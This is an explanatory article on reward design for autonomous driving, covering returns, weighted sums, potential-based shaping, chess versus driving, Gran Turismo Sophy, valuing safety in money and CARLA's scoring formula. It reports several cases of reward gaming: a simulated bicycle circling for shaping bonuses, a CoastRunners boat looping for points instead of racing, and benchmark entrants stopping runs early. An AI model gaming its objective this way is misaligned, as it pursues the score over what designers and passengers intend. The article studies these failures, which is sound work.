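# Whether a single scalar objective can capture intended behaviour in complex tasks such as autonomous driving

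## What is a scalar objective, and why do learning systems need one?

A scalar objective gives each behaviour a single real number, so that an optimiser (any procedure that searches for the best-scoring option) can rank behaviours and choose between them. Most systems that learn or plan by optimisation depend on one. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, a designer writes a rule that awards points as the program acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to collect more points. Many motion planners for robots and self-driving cars optimise without learning, by generating candidate paths, scoring each one and choosing the best.

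In chess, the number is the result of the game. Driving has no equally convenient number, because a good drive is safe, reasonably quick, lawful, comfortable for the passengers and considerate towards everyone outside the car. A single number has to represent all of these qualities. Researchers disagree about whether it can, and their arguments are hard to follow without a few terms from reinforcement learning.

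### One short drive

In this example, a car drives itself from a house to a railway station two kilometres away. Real systems make several decisions a second, but to keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the car makes one a minute.

The car's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *trajectory* is everything that happens in one complete run, here from the parking space to the end of the trip. The same policy produces different trajectories on different days, because traffic lights, pedestrians and other drivers vary.

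*Reward* is the number the car receives at each step. Suppose the designer sets it at −1 for every minute on the road, −0.5 for every hard brake and +20 on arrival. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory. A drive of eight minutes with three hard brakes has a return of 20 − 8 − 1.5 = 10.5. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define the return G of a trajectory τ as this sum. For a drive that passes through T states, and so has T − 1 steps between them, it is

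$$G(\tau) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{T-1}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for step t. The reward function computes it from three things: the state of the car and its surroundings before the step, the action the car takes, and the state that results.

The return scores one drive, but a designer has to choose a policy, which will produce thousands of them. So the quantity to maximise is the *expected return*, the average of G over all the drives that a policy π might produce, each counted by its probability:

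$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,D}[G(\tau)]$$

Here D is the distribution of starting situations. If a brisk policy drives on an empty road on half of all days and a busy road on the other half, its expected return is the average of its returns on the two roads. On the empty road it takes seven minutes and brakes hard once, for a return of 12.5. On the busy road its return is 10.5, so its expected return is 11.5.

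Engineers can't observe J directly, so they estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns. The estimate is right on average but can mislead badly about rare events. If the policy crashes once in a thousand drives, a hundred test drives will contain no crash about 90% of the time, and the policy will then look better than it is.

Many algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below one, for each step of delay. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) include a discount when they define the driving problem in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*. Murphy (2025) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with steps of a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. At that setting, a crash ten seconds away counts for about 0.6% of its full penalty. Knox and colleagues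 leave the discount out when they evaluate an objective, on the grounds that it helps the algorithm to learn but isn't part of what people want from a drive that has an end. The formulas above also omit it for this reason.

### Why an optimiser needs one number

Roughly speaking, many learning algorithms alternate between estimating J for one or more policies and using those estimates to pick a new policy to try. In the policy gradient methods that Murphy describes, the policy is a function with adjustable parameters, often a neural network. The algorithm estimates which small change to the parameters would raise J, makes that change and repeats.

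To search for the best policy, a learning system must be able to compare any two candidates. A single score per policy always allows this, because either one score is higher or the two are equal. If speed and smoothness are scored separately, and one policy is faster while the other is smoother, the scores don't settle which is better. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that several objectives supply only a partial ordering, and that someone has to add information to complete it. The same problem arises in the parameter search, where a change that makes the car faster but rougher can't be classed as better or worse until someone decides how much extra roughness is acceptable for each minute saved.

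Other fields use nearly the same quantity under other names. Control engineers minimise a *cost*, which is the return with its sign reversed, so most arguments about driving rewards apply unchanged to driving costs. They use the word for the score of a single step as well as for the whole run. In evolutionary algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, the *fitness* of a policy is often the plain average return over the runs actually carried out, whereas J is the true expectation. Economists and decision theorists use *utility* and expected utility. A utility function gives each trajectory one number, but that number need not be a sum of step-by-step rewards, so utility is a broader concept than return.

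### The weighted sum

The station drive example used a *weighted sum*, the standard way to build such a number. A weighted sum combines *attributes*, which are measurable things that matter for the task, in this case minutes on the road, hard brakes and arrival. It multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds the results.

Compare two drives to the station, both of which arrive. Only the weight on hard braking differs between the last two columns.

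| Drive | Minutes | Hard brakes | Return at −0.5 per brake | Return at −1 per brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 8 | 3 | 10.5 | 9 |
| Calm | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The brisk drive saves two minutes but adds three hard brakes, so it ranks above the calm drive only when the weight is below two thirds of a point per brake. The lower weight meets that condition and the higher one doesn't. A weight is thus an exchange rate: at −0.5 per brake, one hard brake is as bad as half a minute's delay. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change it. The correct rate depends on what passengers mind and on who else was near the car when it braked, so it can't be found by measuring the car or the road.

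Current driving research uses the same method. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) is a weighted sum of four terms: distance covered along the lane, speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, a penalty for straying from the lane centre, and a final reward that is positive for completing the route and negative for a collision or for leaving the road. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) describes the weighted sum as common and effective in reinforcement learning. It is attractive partly because, according to *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024), it turns a task with several objectives into an equivalent task with one ordinary reward, so existing algorithms run on it without modification.

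Despite the reversal in the table, changing the weights often has little effect. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports tests of a planner whose weights include −1.5 for collision, 0.9 for progress and 0.15 for comfort. On a benchmark of hard driving scenarios, different combinations of weights had only a minor effect on performance, while deleting a term caused a noticeable drop. This is consistent with the table, where the winner is the same for any brake weight from zero up to two thirds. Changing a weight matters when it changes which available behaviour scores highest, and how often that happens depends on the scenarios in the test.

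A scalar objective can also combine terms by multiplication. *Plan-R1* (2025) multiplies a set of safety indicators, each either 0 or 1, by a weighted sum of softer terms in which comfort has weight 2 and progress weight 1. If any predicted position lies outside the drivable area, the product is zero regardless of the softer terms. So an objection to weighted sums does not necessarily apply to every scalar objective.

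### Many attributes, one number or several

Driving has many attributes, but it is *multi-objective* in the technical sense only if the criteria stay separate during learning, with their combination made later or left open. Knox and colleagues call driving a multiattribute problem, meaning that the designer measures many things and combines them into one number before training, and the optimiser works on that number alone.

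*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a traveller who cares about time, cost, comfort and reliability. If she can state her preferences as a weighted sum, conventional optimisation will find her the best journey. If she can't, or if her priorities shift on the day of an important meeting, she may do better with a range of policies, each the best for a different balance of priorities, and choose between them that morning. Knox and colleagues make a similar case for driving, using fuel costs. When the price of petrol changes, a system that kept fuel use as a separate score can apply a new weight without relearning everything.

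Keeping criteria separate postpones the trade-off between them and may leave it to someone better placed to make it, but rarely removes it. A car can take only one route to the station, so whoever or whatever selects its policy has to rank the candidates.

### Reward shaping

An untrained policy steers more or less at random and will hardly ever reach the station, so the algorithm almost never sees the +20 it is supposed to maximise. Designers respond with *reward shaping*, which makes learning easier by adding extra reward for behaviour they believe will help, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Keeping to the centre is not the purpose of a journey, though, and a good driver moves away from it when a cyclist wobbles at the kerb. Rewards for outcomes such as arrivals and collisions differ from shaping, but the line between the two is sometimes blurred in driving, which has no official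 definition of success. Knox and colleagues summarise the standard textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a classic case of a reward producing unintended behaviour. The learning system controlled a simulated bicycle and received a bonus for riding towards a goal, but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the bonus on every lap.

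Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the bicycle example with simple arithmetic. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction raises the reward for that step to 2, while a step back still has a reward of −1. One step forward and one step back therefore give a net reward of 1. The rider can repeat this forever, so circling earns more than reaching the goal.

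The repair comes from the 1999 paper that the slides explain, in which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out what a designer can add to a reward without changing which policies are best. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays only for changes in it. A move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. Together, the two steps give −2, the same as without shaping.

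Without discounting, this works in general because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once over a whole trajectory, leaving only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If all endings have potential zero, all trajectories from the same start shift by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. The result covers every policy, not just the best one, which is useful because training usually stops short of the optimum. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also states the converse, that any other kind of addition may make a worse policy come out on top unless the designer can assume more about the task.

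The condition on endings matters in driving. If the potential is the distance covered towards the station, a car that crashes halfway has already collected a kilometre's worth of extra reward, and safe shaping requires the designer to subtract it at the moment of the crash. If the car keeps the progress bonus after a collision, the bonus is part of the objective, which then assigns value to driving halfway and crashing.

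### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether any single number can rank policies the way people intend is a question for mathematics and philosophy, and driving experiments will not answer it. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising expected cumulative reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues try to state the exact conditions under which this is true.

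A suitable scalar objective may exist even if no design team can write it down. Designers have to list the relevant attributes, find a way to measure each one, and decide how much of one to trade for another. Knox and colleagues found faults in most of the published driving rewards they examined, which is evidence that writing a suitable objective is difficult, not that none exists.

A system trained on a flawless objective may still not behave as intended, because the algorithm may settle on a poor policy or never encounter some situations in training. Suppose the station car has learned to brake hard at every green light. An engineer can compute the return of that drive and of the same drive without the braking, a comparison that Knox and colleagues recommend for finding loopholes. If the drive with the braking has the higher return, the objective is probably at fault. If it has the lower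 return, the objective ranks these two drives correctly and the training fell short. When research reports crash counts without returns, it is hard to tell whether the objective or the training failed. A car may also drive well under a faulty objective because the optimiser was too weak to exploit the fault, and a stronger optimiser may exploit it later.

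## Why is winning or losing enough for chess but not for driving?

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and the results of its own games. The program started with random moves and trained by *self-play*, which means it played against a copy of itself. The only reward came at the end of each game, as an outcome z of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, so the return of a game is just z.

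One number at the end of a long game gives little information about which moves were good. AlphaZero's neural network fills the gap. Given a position s, it outputs a probability for each move, p, and a value v, which estimates the expected outcome from s. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulated continuations, mostly through moves that the network rates highly, and the number of visits to each move yields an improved set of move probabilities π. After the game, a learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

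$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The squared difference pulls the predicted value towards the actual result, z. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last term, with a constant c, keeps the parameters small. The program then has a score for every position, which designers hope to get from reward shaping, but the score is only a forecast of z, so nobody has to decide how to weigh king safety against pawns.

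Stockfish, the 2016 champion among chess programs, rated positions with a weighted sum of handcrafted features, including material, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero overtook it after four hours of training, and the fully trained program won 28 and drew 72 of a hundred games against it. Stockfish's formula looks much like a driving reward, but chess programmers can check their weights against the results of games. If a higher weight on king safety leads to more losses, it is a bad weight. Driving has no such final result that programmers could use to correct the weight on hard braking.

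Even the chess objective contains one trade-off, between a certain draw and a gamble on winning. Scoring a loss, draw and win as −1, 0 and +1 gives a certain draw the same value as an even chance of winning or losing. Tournaments usually award 0, ½ and 1 point, which are also evenly spaced, so the competition rules set this trade-off too.

### What makes the result sufficient

The result of a chess game is a sufficient objective because the rules define success, the game is closed, the players' interests are strictly opposed, and any legal way of winning is acceptable, none of which is true of driving.

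The rules of chess define checkmate as a win, so nobody can dispute that a particular checkmate was a success. Arriving without a collision is only part of what people want from a drive, and even that part needs interpretation. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) test simulated cars among recordings of human traffic. Recorded cars sometimes hit the test car from behind, so they separately count the collisions that the test car caused. They call the choice of a fair benchmark for avoiding collisions an open question.

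In chess, the position and a few counters, such as the number of repetitions, contain everything that can affect the result. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could simulate games exactly. A driving simulator can only approximate pedestrians and wet roads. Cornelisse and colleagues train on nine-second scenes and leave open how well their results apply to real streets. Driving also affects people whom the objective may not cover, such as a resident woken by a car horn at night. If the reward has no term for noise, the optimiser will favour even the smallest gain elsewhere, however much noise it causes.

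In chess, if one player's result is z, the other's is −z. A program can therefore learn well by playing against a copy of itself, because the copy gains from exploiting every weakness. A policy that holds up against the best possible replies will do at least as well when an unfamiliar opponent makes mistakes. On the road, another driver's mistake can injure both parties, and most encounters go well or badly for everyone involved.

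Finally, the score for a chess game doesn't reflect the style of play. In the games that Silver and colleagues print, AlphaZero wins one in 52 moves and another in 117, and both count as +1. But passengers and other road users care a great deal about how a car reaches its destination.

### What "reach the destination safely" leaves open

Cornelisse and colleagues call driving a mixed-motive game because each driver has a private goal, getting somewhere safely, but must also coordinate with others through shared norms and expectations. A reward for the private goal alone doesn't specify those norms, so a car that learns to "reach a destination safely" may do so "in reverse, sideways, or on the wrong side of the road".

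Cornelisse and colleagues present this as something the objective permits, but their own experiment produced milder behaviour. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The cars mostly followed sensible routes, with an average sideways error of 2.4 metres from the recorded human driver's position. The error along the direction of travel was 13.3 metres, mainly because the cars drove very fast. The reward has no term for speed, and Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the cars' speed to discounting, which makes an earlier arrival worth more. Human drivers want to arrive on time but rarely try to arrive as early as possible.

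### Conventions that work only among copies

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and each must keep left or right. Both receive +1 if they pass and −1 if they collide.

| | Other car keeps left | Other car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeps left | +1 | −1 |
| Car keeps right | −1 | +1 |

If the other car keeps left with probability q, keeping left has an expected return of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 and keeping right has 1 − 2q, so left is better when q exceeds one half. In self-play the other car is a copy that starts out nearly random, so q begins close to one half. A chance fluctuation then tips it towards one side, and the preference reinforces itself. If the copies settle on the left, they get the highest possible return with one another, but the same policy scores −1 every time it meets a person who keeps right.

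Cornelisse and colleagues point to the same problem in Hanabi and Diplomacy. In Hanabi, a card game, players see everyone's cards except their own, share a single score and depend on a limited number of hints. Two copies of an agent trained by self-play might come to use a hint about colour to mean "play your newest card", which a human partner would have no reason to guess. In Diplomacy, a board game, seven players compete for control of Europe but rarely get far without help from a rival. In both games, self-play can produce conventions that are consistent among copies but transfer poorly to human partners. Diplomacy has winners and losers, as chess does, but with seven players, one player's gain need not be every other player's loss. Alliances therefore matter, and so do people's habits in forming them.

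In Hanabi, the fault lies in how the score is averaged, since the rules define the score itself exactly. The expected return J depends on the other players as well as on the policy, but self-play computes it with copies of the policy in their place. Training therefore maximises the score with copies as a substitute for the score with people. This substitute is good in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, but it can be very poor in a game where players must coordinate.

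Cars trained by self-play alone drive somewhat worse in human traffic than among copies of themselves. Those trained by Cornelisse and colleagues collided in 1.0% of scenes among copies and in 2.7% among recorded human traffic, where they were at fault in 2.1%. Recorded cars can't react, which probably explains some of the difference. Cars trained against the recordings showed the opposite pattern, with at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes among recordings and 0.8–1.2% among copies, so policies seem to adapt to the cars they train with. Cornelisse and colleagues narrow the gap with 30 minutes of human driving data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses self-play with a weighted sum of many reward terms.

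### A boat race that the winner never finished

Games can have unsuitable objectives too. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed the points would reflect success in the race and used them as the reward.

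The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and never needed to finish the course. Its average score was 20% higher than human players', and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which makes the boat's case similar to that of the circling bicycle. But the bicycle's designers added a bonus to a task of their own, whereas the boat's points were the game's official score. The lagoon was a very good place to score points, and staying there counts as a failure only because the researchers wanted the boat to race.

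### Gran Turismo Sophy and the price of fair conduct

Gran Turismo Sophy, a program by Sony AI, beat some of the world's best players of the racing game Gran Turismo. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its reward as a hand-tuned weighted sum of eight terms. The program received this reward ten times a second.

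| Term | Value before weighting |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line; zero while off the course |
| Off-course penalty | Minus the time off the course, times speed squared |
| Wall penalty | Minus the time in contact with a wall, times speed squared |
| Tyre-slip penalty | More negative as the tyres slide away from the direction they point in |
| Passing bonus | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, or minus the metres lost |
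| Any-collision penalty | −1 for contact with another car, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end penalty | Minus the squared difference in velocity, for hitting a car in front |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | −1 for certain collisions, such as sideswiping a car on a straight |

The mix of reward terms varied by track. On the fast Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, the team dropped the tyre-slip term, used plain speed in the off-course penalty and added the unsporting-collision term, which it used on no other track.

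Rewarding progress taught the car to drive fast but not to win. It learned to follow a fast opponent and collect progress reward without risking a crash. The passing bonus corrected this. It subtracts as much for losing ground as it adds for gaining it, so the car couldn't earn extra reward by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking.

Fair conduct was harder to reward. In racing, stewards review incidents and decide which driver deserves a penalty, using ambiguous rules and considering the context. The game's data showed when cars touched, but not who was to blame. Alisa Devlic, one of the researchers, recalls in Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On* that the team had neither precisely defined rules nor a dataset to learn from. When the researchers tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. The team therefore penalised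 every collision regardless of fault, with extra penalties for the worst kinds. On the Sarthe track, raising the general penalty made the car very timid, so that track needed its own term.

Self-play alone was also inadequate here. A human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than a copy of the agent would, and an agent that has trained only against copies of itself then hits the human's car from behind and is penalised. Wurman and colleagues note that in Go and chess, one player's poor move doesn't get the other player penalised. They trained their agent against a mixture of older agents and the game's slower built-in drivers.

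Training produced many candidate policies that differed slightly in skill and manners, and a committee, rather than the weighted sum, chose the final one using race statistics, videos and test drivers' opinions. Sophy's team lost to four top human players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021. After changes to the training, the opponents and some of the rewards, it won the October rematch by 104 to 52. On the Sarthe track it still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one.

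Later work on Gran Turismo has kept this kind of reward. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) uses separate penalties for taking shortcuts, hitting barriers and making contact with other cars. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) adjusts the weights on collisions and overtaking to make a car more or less aggressive.

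In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write the reward code from a one-sentence request to win while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. When a person commented on the best agent of each round, all ten runs produced a final agent that stayed within limits on contact and off-course time, which are a rough measure of sportsmanship. When a language model commented instead, only three of ten did. People who knew the game agreed with one another 79% of the time about which of two partly trained agents better fitted the request, whereas people who know the rules of chess agree about who won.

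### Scores that define success and scores that stand in for it

The important distinction is between tasks whose score defines success and tasks whose score only approximates it, and a single game can include both. In Gran Turismo's time trials, the fastest valid lap wins. Sophy took corners along unfamiliar lines in these trials, and champions who raced against its times said they had learned from those lines. In races with other cars, where the reward approximated the stewards' judgement, unfamiliar behaviour was often a fault the designers had to correct.

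A proxy reward can agree with the real aim on most behaviour and still fail when it is optimised. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls two reward functions *unhackable* if raising the expected return on one can never lower the expected return on the other. If every policy is available, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. For a finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable pairs always exist. Whether a driving reward is a safe proxy therefore depends both on how closely it matches what people want and on which policies the optimiser can reach.

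## What would an objective for driving have to measure?

Knox and colleagues name eight attributes that contribute to the value of a drive: progress to the destination, time on the road, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel consumption, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The last covers people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, the authority that builds and repairs the road, pollution and the climate.

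The statistics that regulators collect are much narrower. When Knox and colleagues wrote, California required companies to report the miles they drove per disengagement, which occurs when the autonomous mode shuts off or the safety driver takes over. It also required a report of each collision, from which analysts sometimes calculate miles per collision. Each figure covers only distance and a count of one kind of bad event, and the two figures can move in opposite directions. A cautious safety driver who takes over early prevents collisions but adds disengagements, so miles per collision rises while miles per disengagement falls.

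Attributes can also overlap. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count a dented bumper, but only the collision penalty counts an injured cyclist, and only the repair penalty counts tyres worn by hard cornering. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the harm from a collision into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs to the car. The designer can then leave repairs out of the collision penalty, because the repair penalty already includes them.

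The right balance between attributes depends on whose interests count. Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi and ride-sharing companies, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, nearby pedestrians and residents, and society at large. The weight each group deserves varies between vehicles, and may vary between regions even for one car, because driving cultures differ. A designer could write a separate objective for each setting, or a single objective that takes the setting as an input and still returns one number. Either way, somebody has to judge whether the objective serves the people concerned, who may disagree. Knox and colleagues found no established method for measuring how well a utility function serves stakeholders.

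### Progress, law and passenger experience

To see how hard the measuring is, Knox and colleagues try to define three of the eight attributes. Progress looks easiest. If $d_t$ is the length of route remaining at step t, and $d_0$ is the length at the start, the car could receive

$$\frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_0}$$

at each step. These fractions add up to 1 over a completed trip.

A car that always stops halfway scores 0.5 for progress on every trip. A car that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.5. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second car, since a passenger whose trip is cancelled at home can make other plans. Changing the weight on progress cannot separate the two cars, because the attribute itself gives equal credit for equal distances and both cars average the same.

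An objective that rewards only arrival would treat a passenger dropped one street from the station like one who never left home. Knox and colleagues suggest that the measure should perhaps reflect how useful each stopping point is to the passenger. They suspect that a stop far from both the start and the destination is generally the least useful. The value of a stopping point also depends on the errand. Stopping short of a pharmacy matters much more to a passenger who needs urgent medicine than to one who wants a snack. A passenger could tell the car that a trip is important, but otherwise the car can only roughly estimate its importance.

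An obvious measure of lawbreaking is the penalty for each offence. But penalties include fines, hours spent with the police and in court, and sometimes time in prison, and there is no obvious rate for converting one into another. They also leave out harm to other people and the cost of enforcement. If the designer adds these, some may already be counted under collisions. The designer would also need machine-readable driving laws and penalties for every region. And if the objective counts only the penalties the car incurs, offences that nobody notices are left out.

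Passenger experience needs its own attribute because a ride can be safe and still unpleasant. When a driver brakes later than a passenger would like, the passenger may briefly fear that the driver hasn't seen the hazard. If no collision follows, a collision count doesn't capture that fear. The designer could average passengers' ratings of each ride, but people report their own experiences with bias, and a survey after every trip may annoy them. Knox and colleagues suggest watching what passengers do instead, such as whether they use the service again. But people also return to a service because it is cheap or has no competitor. It is still unclear what "passenger experience" should include.

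### Pricing everything in money

Even well-defined attributes come in different units, and designers often choose the weights between them by trial and error. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every attribute in money, so that the designer can add them without weights. The utility of a drive would then be the change it causes in expected net profit, summed over all stakeholders. For outcomes without a market price, the designer would estimate what people are willing to pay.

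Knox and colleagues were surprised at how readily some outcomes, even the risk of death, convert to money. Government agencies use a *value of statistical life*, which prices small reductions in the risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million.

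That is also the current American figure. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Knox and colleagues cite the 2020 figure, $11.6 million. The department set the figure at $9.1 million for 2012 in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013*, and it has risen from there every year with prices and real incomes.

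To use the figure in a car, suppose a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, or about 33 cents a minute. Overtaking a lorry to save one minute breaks even if it adds a 1-in-43-million risk of a death. At the 2020 figure, the break-even risk is 1 in 35 million, so a car that still used the old price would accept about a fifth more risk to save the same minute. Inflation explains part of the difference, and it also raises the value of time. But growth in real incomes can change the price of safety relative to fuel or repairs, so a designer has to keep the prices up to date.

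One objection to pricing is that the department's figure is meant for regulations and investments, which slightly change the risks of many unidentified people. A car that does not brake for a particular pedestrian may impose a large risk on one person. The amount people would pay to avoid a tiny risk is poor evidence of how much they would want in return for taking a large one, and many would not accept near-certain death for any sum.

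A total across stakeholders also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the overtaking example, the passenger gains the minute, while an oncoming driver bears much of the risk and gets nothing. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so a car that priced each passenger's time at what that passenger would pay would take more risks with other people's lives when carrying a rich passenger. The department avoids this problem for lives by publishing a single figure for each year. A designer could also use one price for everyone's time, but that would be a decision about fairness, which can't be settled with data on willingness to pay.

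Some attributes, such as a passenger's moment of fear or a resident's lost sleep, have no convincing price. A designer would probably have to ask people how much they value avoiding them, and the answers would have the weaknesses of any survey.

A reward that doesn't use money still makes the trade-off, because the weights in any reward set how much of one outcome is worth giving up for another. Outsiders can compare a price in dollars with an independent figure, but a penalty of −1.5 per collision means little to anyone who doesn't know the rest of the reward.

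### What published rewards measured

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the terms of published driving reward functions into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They found no concrete industry standards for defining these terms, so each research team had devised its own definitions.

For safety, the simplest and a very common term was a fixed penalty for any collision, which treats a slow scrape like hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some rewards varied the penalty according to what the car hit or how much damage it did, although damage is extremely hard to calculate outside a simulator. Another option is to use the car's speed v at impact, with a reward of

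$$-x\,(v^2 + 0.5)$$

where x sets the size of the penalty. With speed in metres per second, an impact at 15 costs about 50 times as much as one at 2.

A collision penalty alone also gives a near miss the same score as a comfortable pass. Some rewards therefore penalised a short distance to other vehicles or a short *time-to-collision*, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. The review favours time-to-collision because a short distance isn't always dangerous. It recommends combining a continuous term like this with a collision penalty that depends on severity and on who was hit.

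Progress terms varied more. Some rewarded only arrival, and one added bonuses at 40% and 60% of the route. Others penalised each time step or rewarded speed, distance or even acceleration. A car can earn a reward for speed or distance travelled while driving away from its destination, so distance along the planned route is a better measure. Several terms set a target speed, often the speed limit, and penalised departures from it, even in fog or heavy traffic.

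Objectives often left out comfort, as in nine publications that Abouelazm and colleagues cite. The others mostly penalised strong acceleration, *jerk* (the rate at which acceleration changes) or abrupt steering, and none covered the full definition that Abouelazm and colleagues considered most suitable. Two penalised hard braking, which safety may require. An industry standard for comfort exists, but it concerns vibrations in the passenger's spine and depends on age, height and length of exposure, so it is impractical for a car whose passengers keep changing.

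The reward functions in the review mostly reduced traffic rules to keeping in lane and staying below the speed limit, with an occasional term for right of way. None strictly enforced the speed limit. Each penalty grew with the excess speed, so a car could speed if it gained enough reward elsewhere. The review also found no mechanism for relaxing a rule when circumstances justify it, for example to let a car cross a line to pass a broken-down van.

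Abouelazm and colleagues found that the rewards across these categories omitted fuel efficiency and cost. None adapted to the driving context, although Knox and colleagues had argued that the right objective depends on that context. Among newer rewards, the one in *Plan-R1* includes comfort, while the four-term reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* has no term for comfort or fuel.

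### CARLA's driving score

Benchmarks face the same problem as rewards, because a leaderboard needs one number per system. CARLA, an open driving simulator, has a public leaderboard on which systems drive set routes through simulated traffic. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score for a route is R × P. Here R is the percentage of the route that the car completes, and P is a penalty factor:

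$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ counts infractions of type j and $c_j$ is the coefficient for that type. The previous version, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* describes, instead multiplied P by a fixed factor for every infraction.

| Infraction | Coefficient in 2.1 | Factor in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.70 | 0.60 |
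| Hitting a static object | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Both versions also penalise a car that drives much more slowly than nearby traffic or stays stuck in a scenario for four minutes. Distance driven off the road earns no credit. The final score is the average over all routes.

Very different drives can have the same score under the current formula:

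| Drive | R | P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops halfway, no infractions | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Finishes, hits one pedestrian | 100 | 1/(1 + 1.0) | 50 |
| Finishes, runs four stop signs | 100 | 1/(1 + 4 × 0.25) | 50 |

The first car strands its passenger and the second may have killed someone. CARLA also reports how often each type of infraction occurs per kilometre, so a reader who checks those rates can tell the systems apart, but the ranking depends on the driving score alone. Each further infraction lowers that score by less than the one before. On a completed route, hitting one pedestrian lowers the score from 100 to 50, a second lowers it to 33 and a third to 25.

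The problem with progress reappears here. A car that stops halfway along every route averages 50, and so does one that completes half its routes perfectly and never starts the others.

The organisers changed the formula in March 2025 because entrants had learned to exploit the old one. According to CARLA's announcement, participants could score more by ending a run early than by trying to finish. Suppose a car runs one red light in each tenth of the route. Under the old rule, stopping after three tenths scores 30 × 0.7³ = 10.3, while finishing scores 100 × 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8. Under the new rule, the same early stop scores 30/(1 + 1.2) = 13.6 and finishing scores 100/(1 + 4) = 20.

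More generally, if infractions add up to a total of k over the whole route at a steady rate, a car that has covered a fraction x of it scores

$$\frac{100x}{1 + kx}$$

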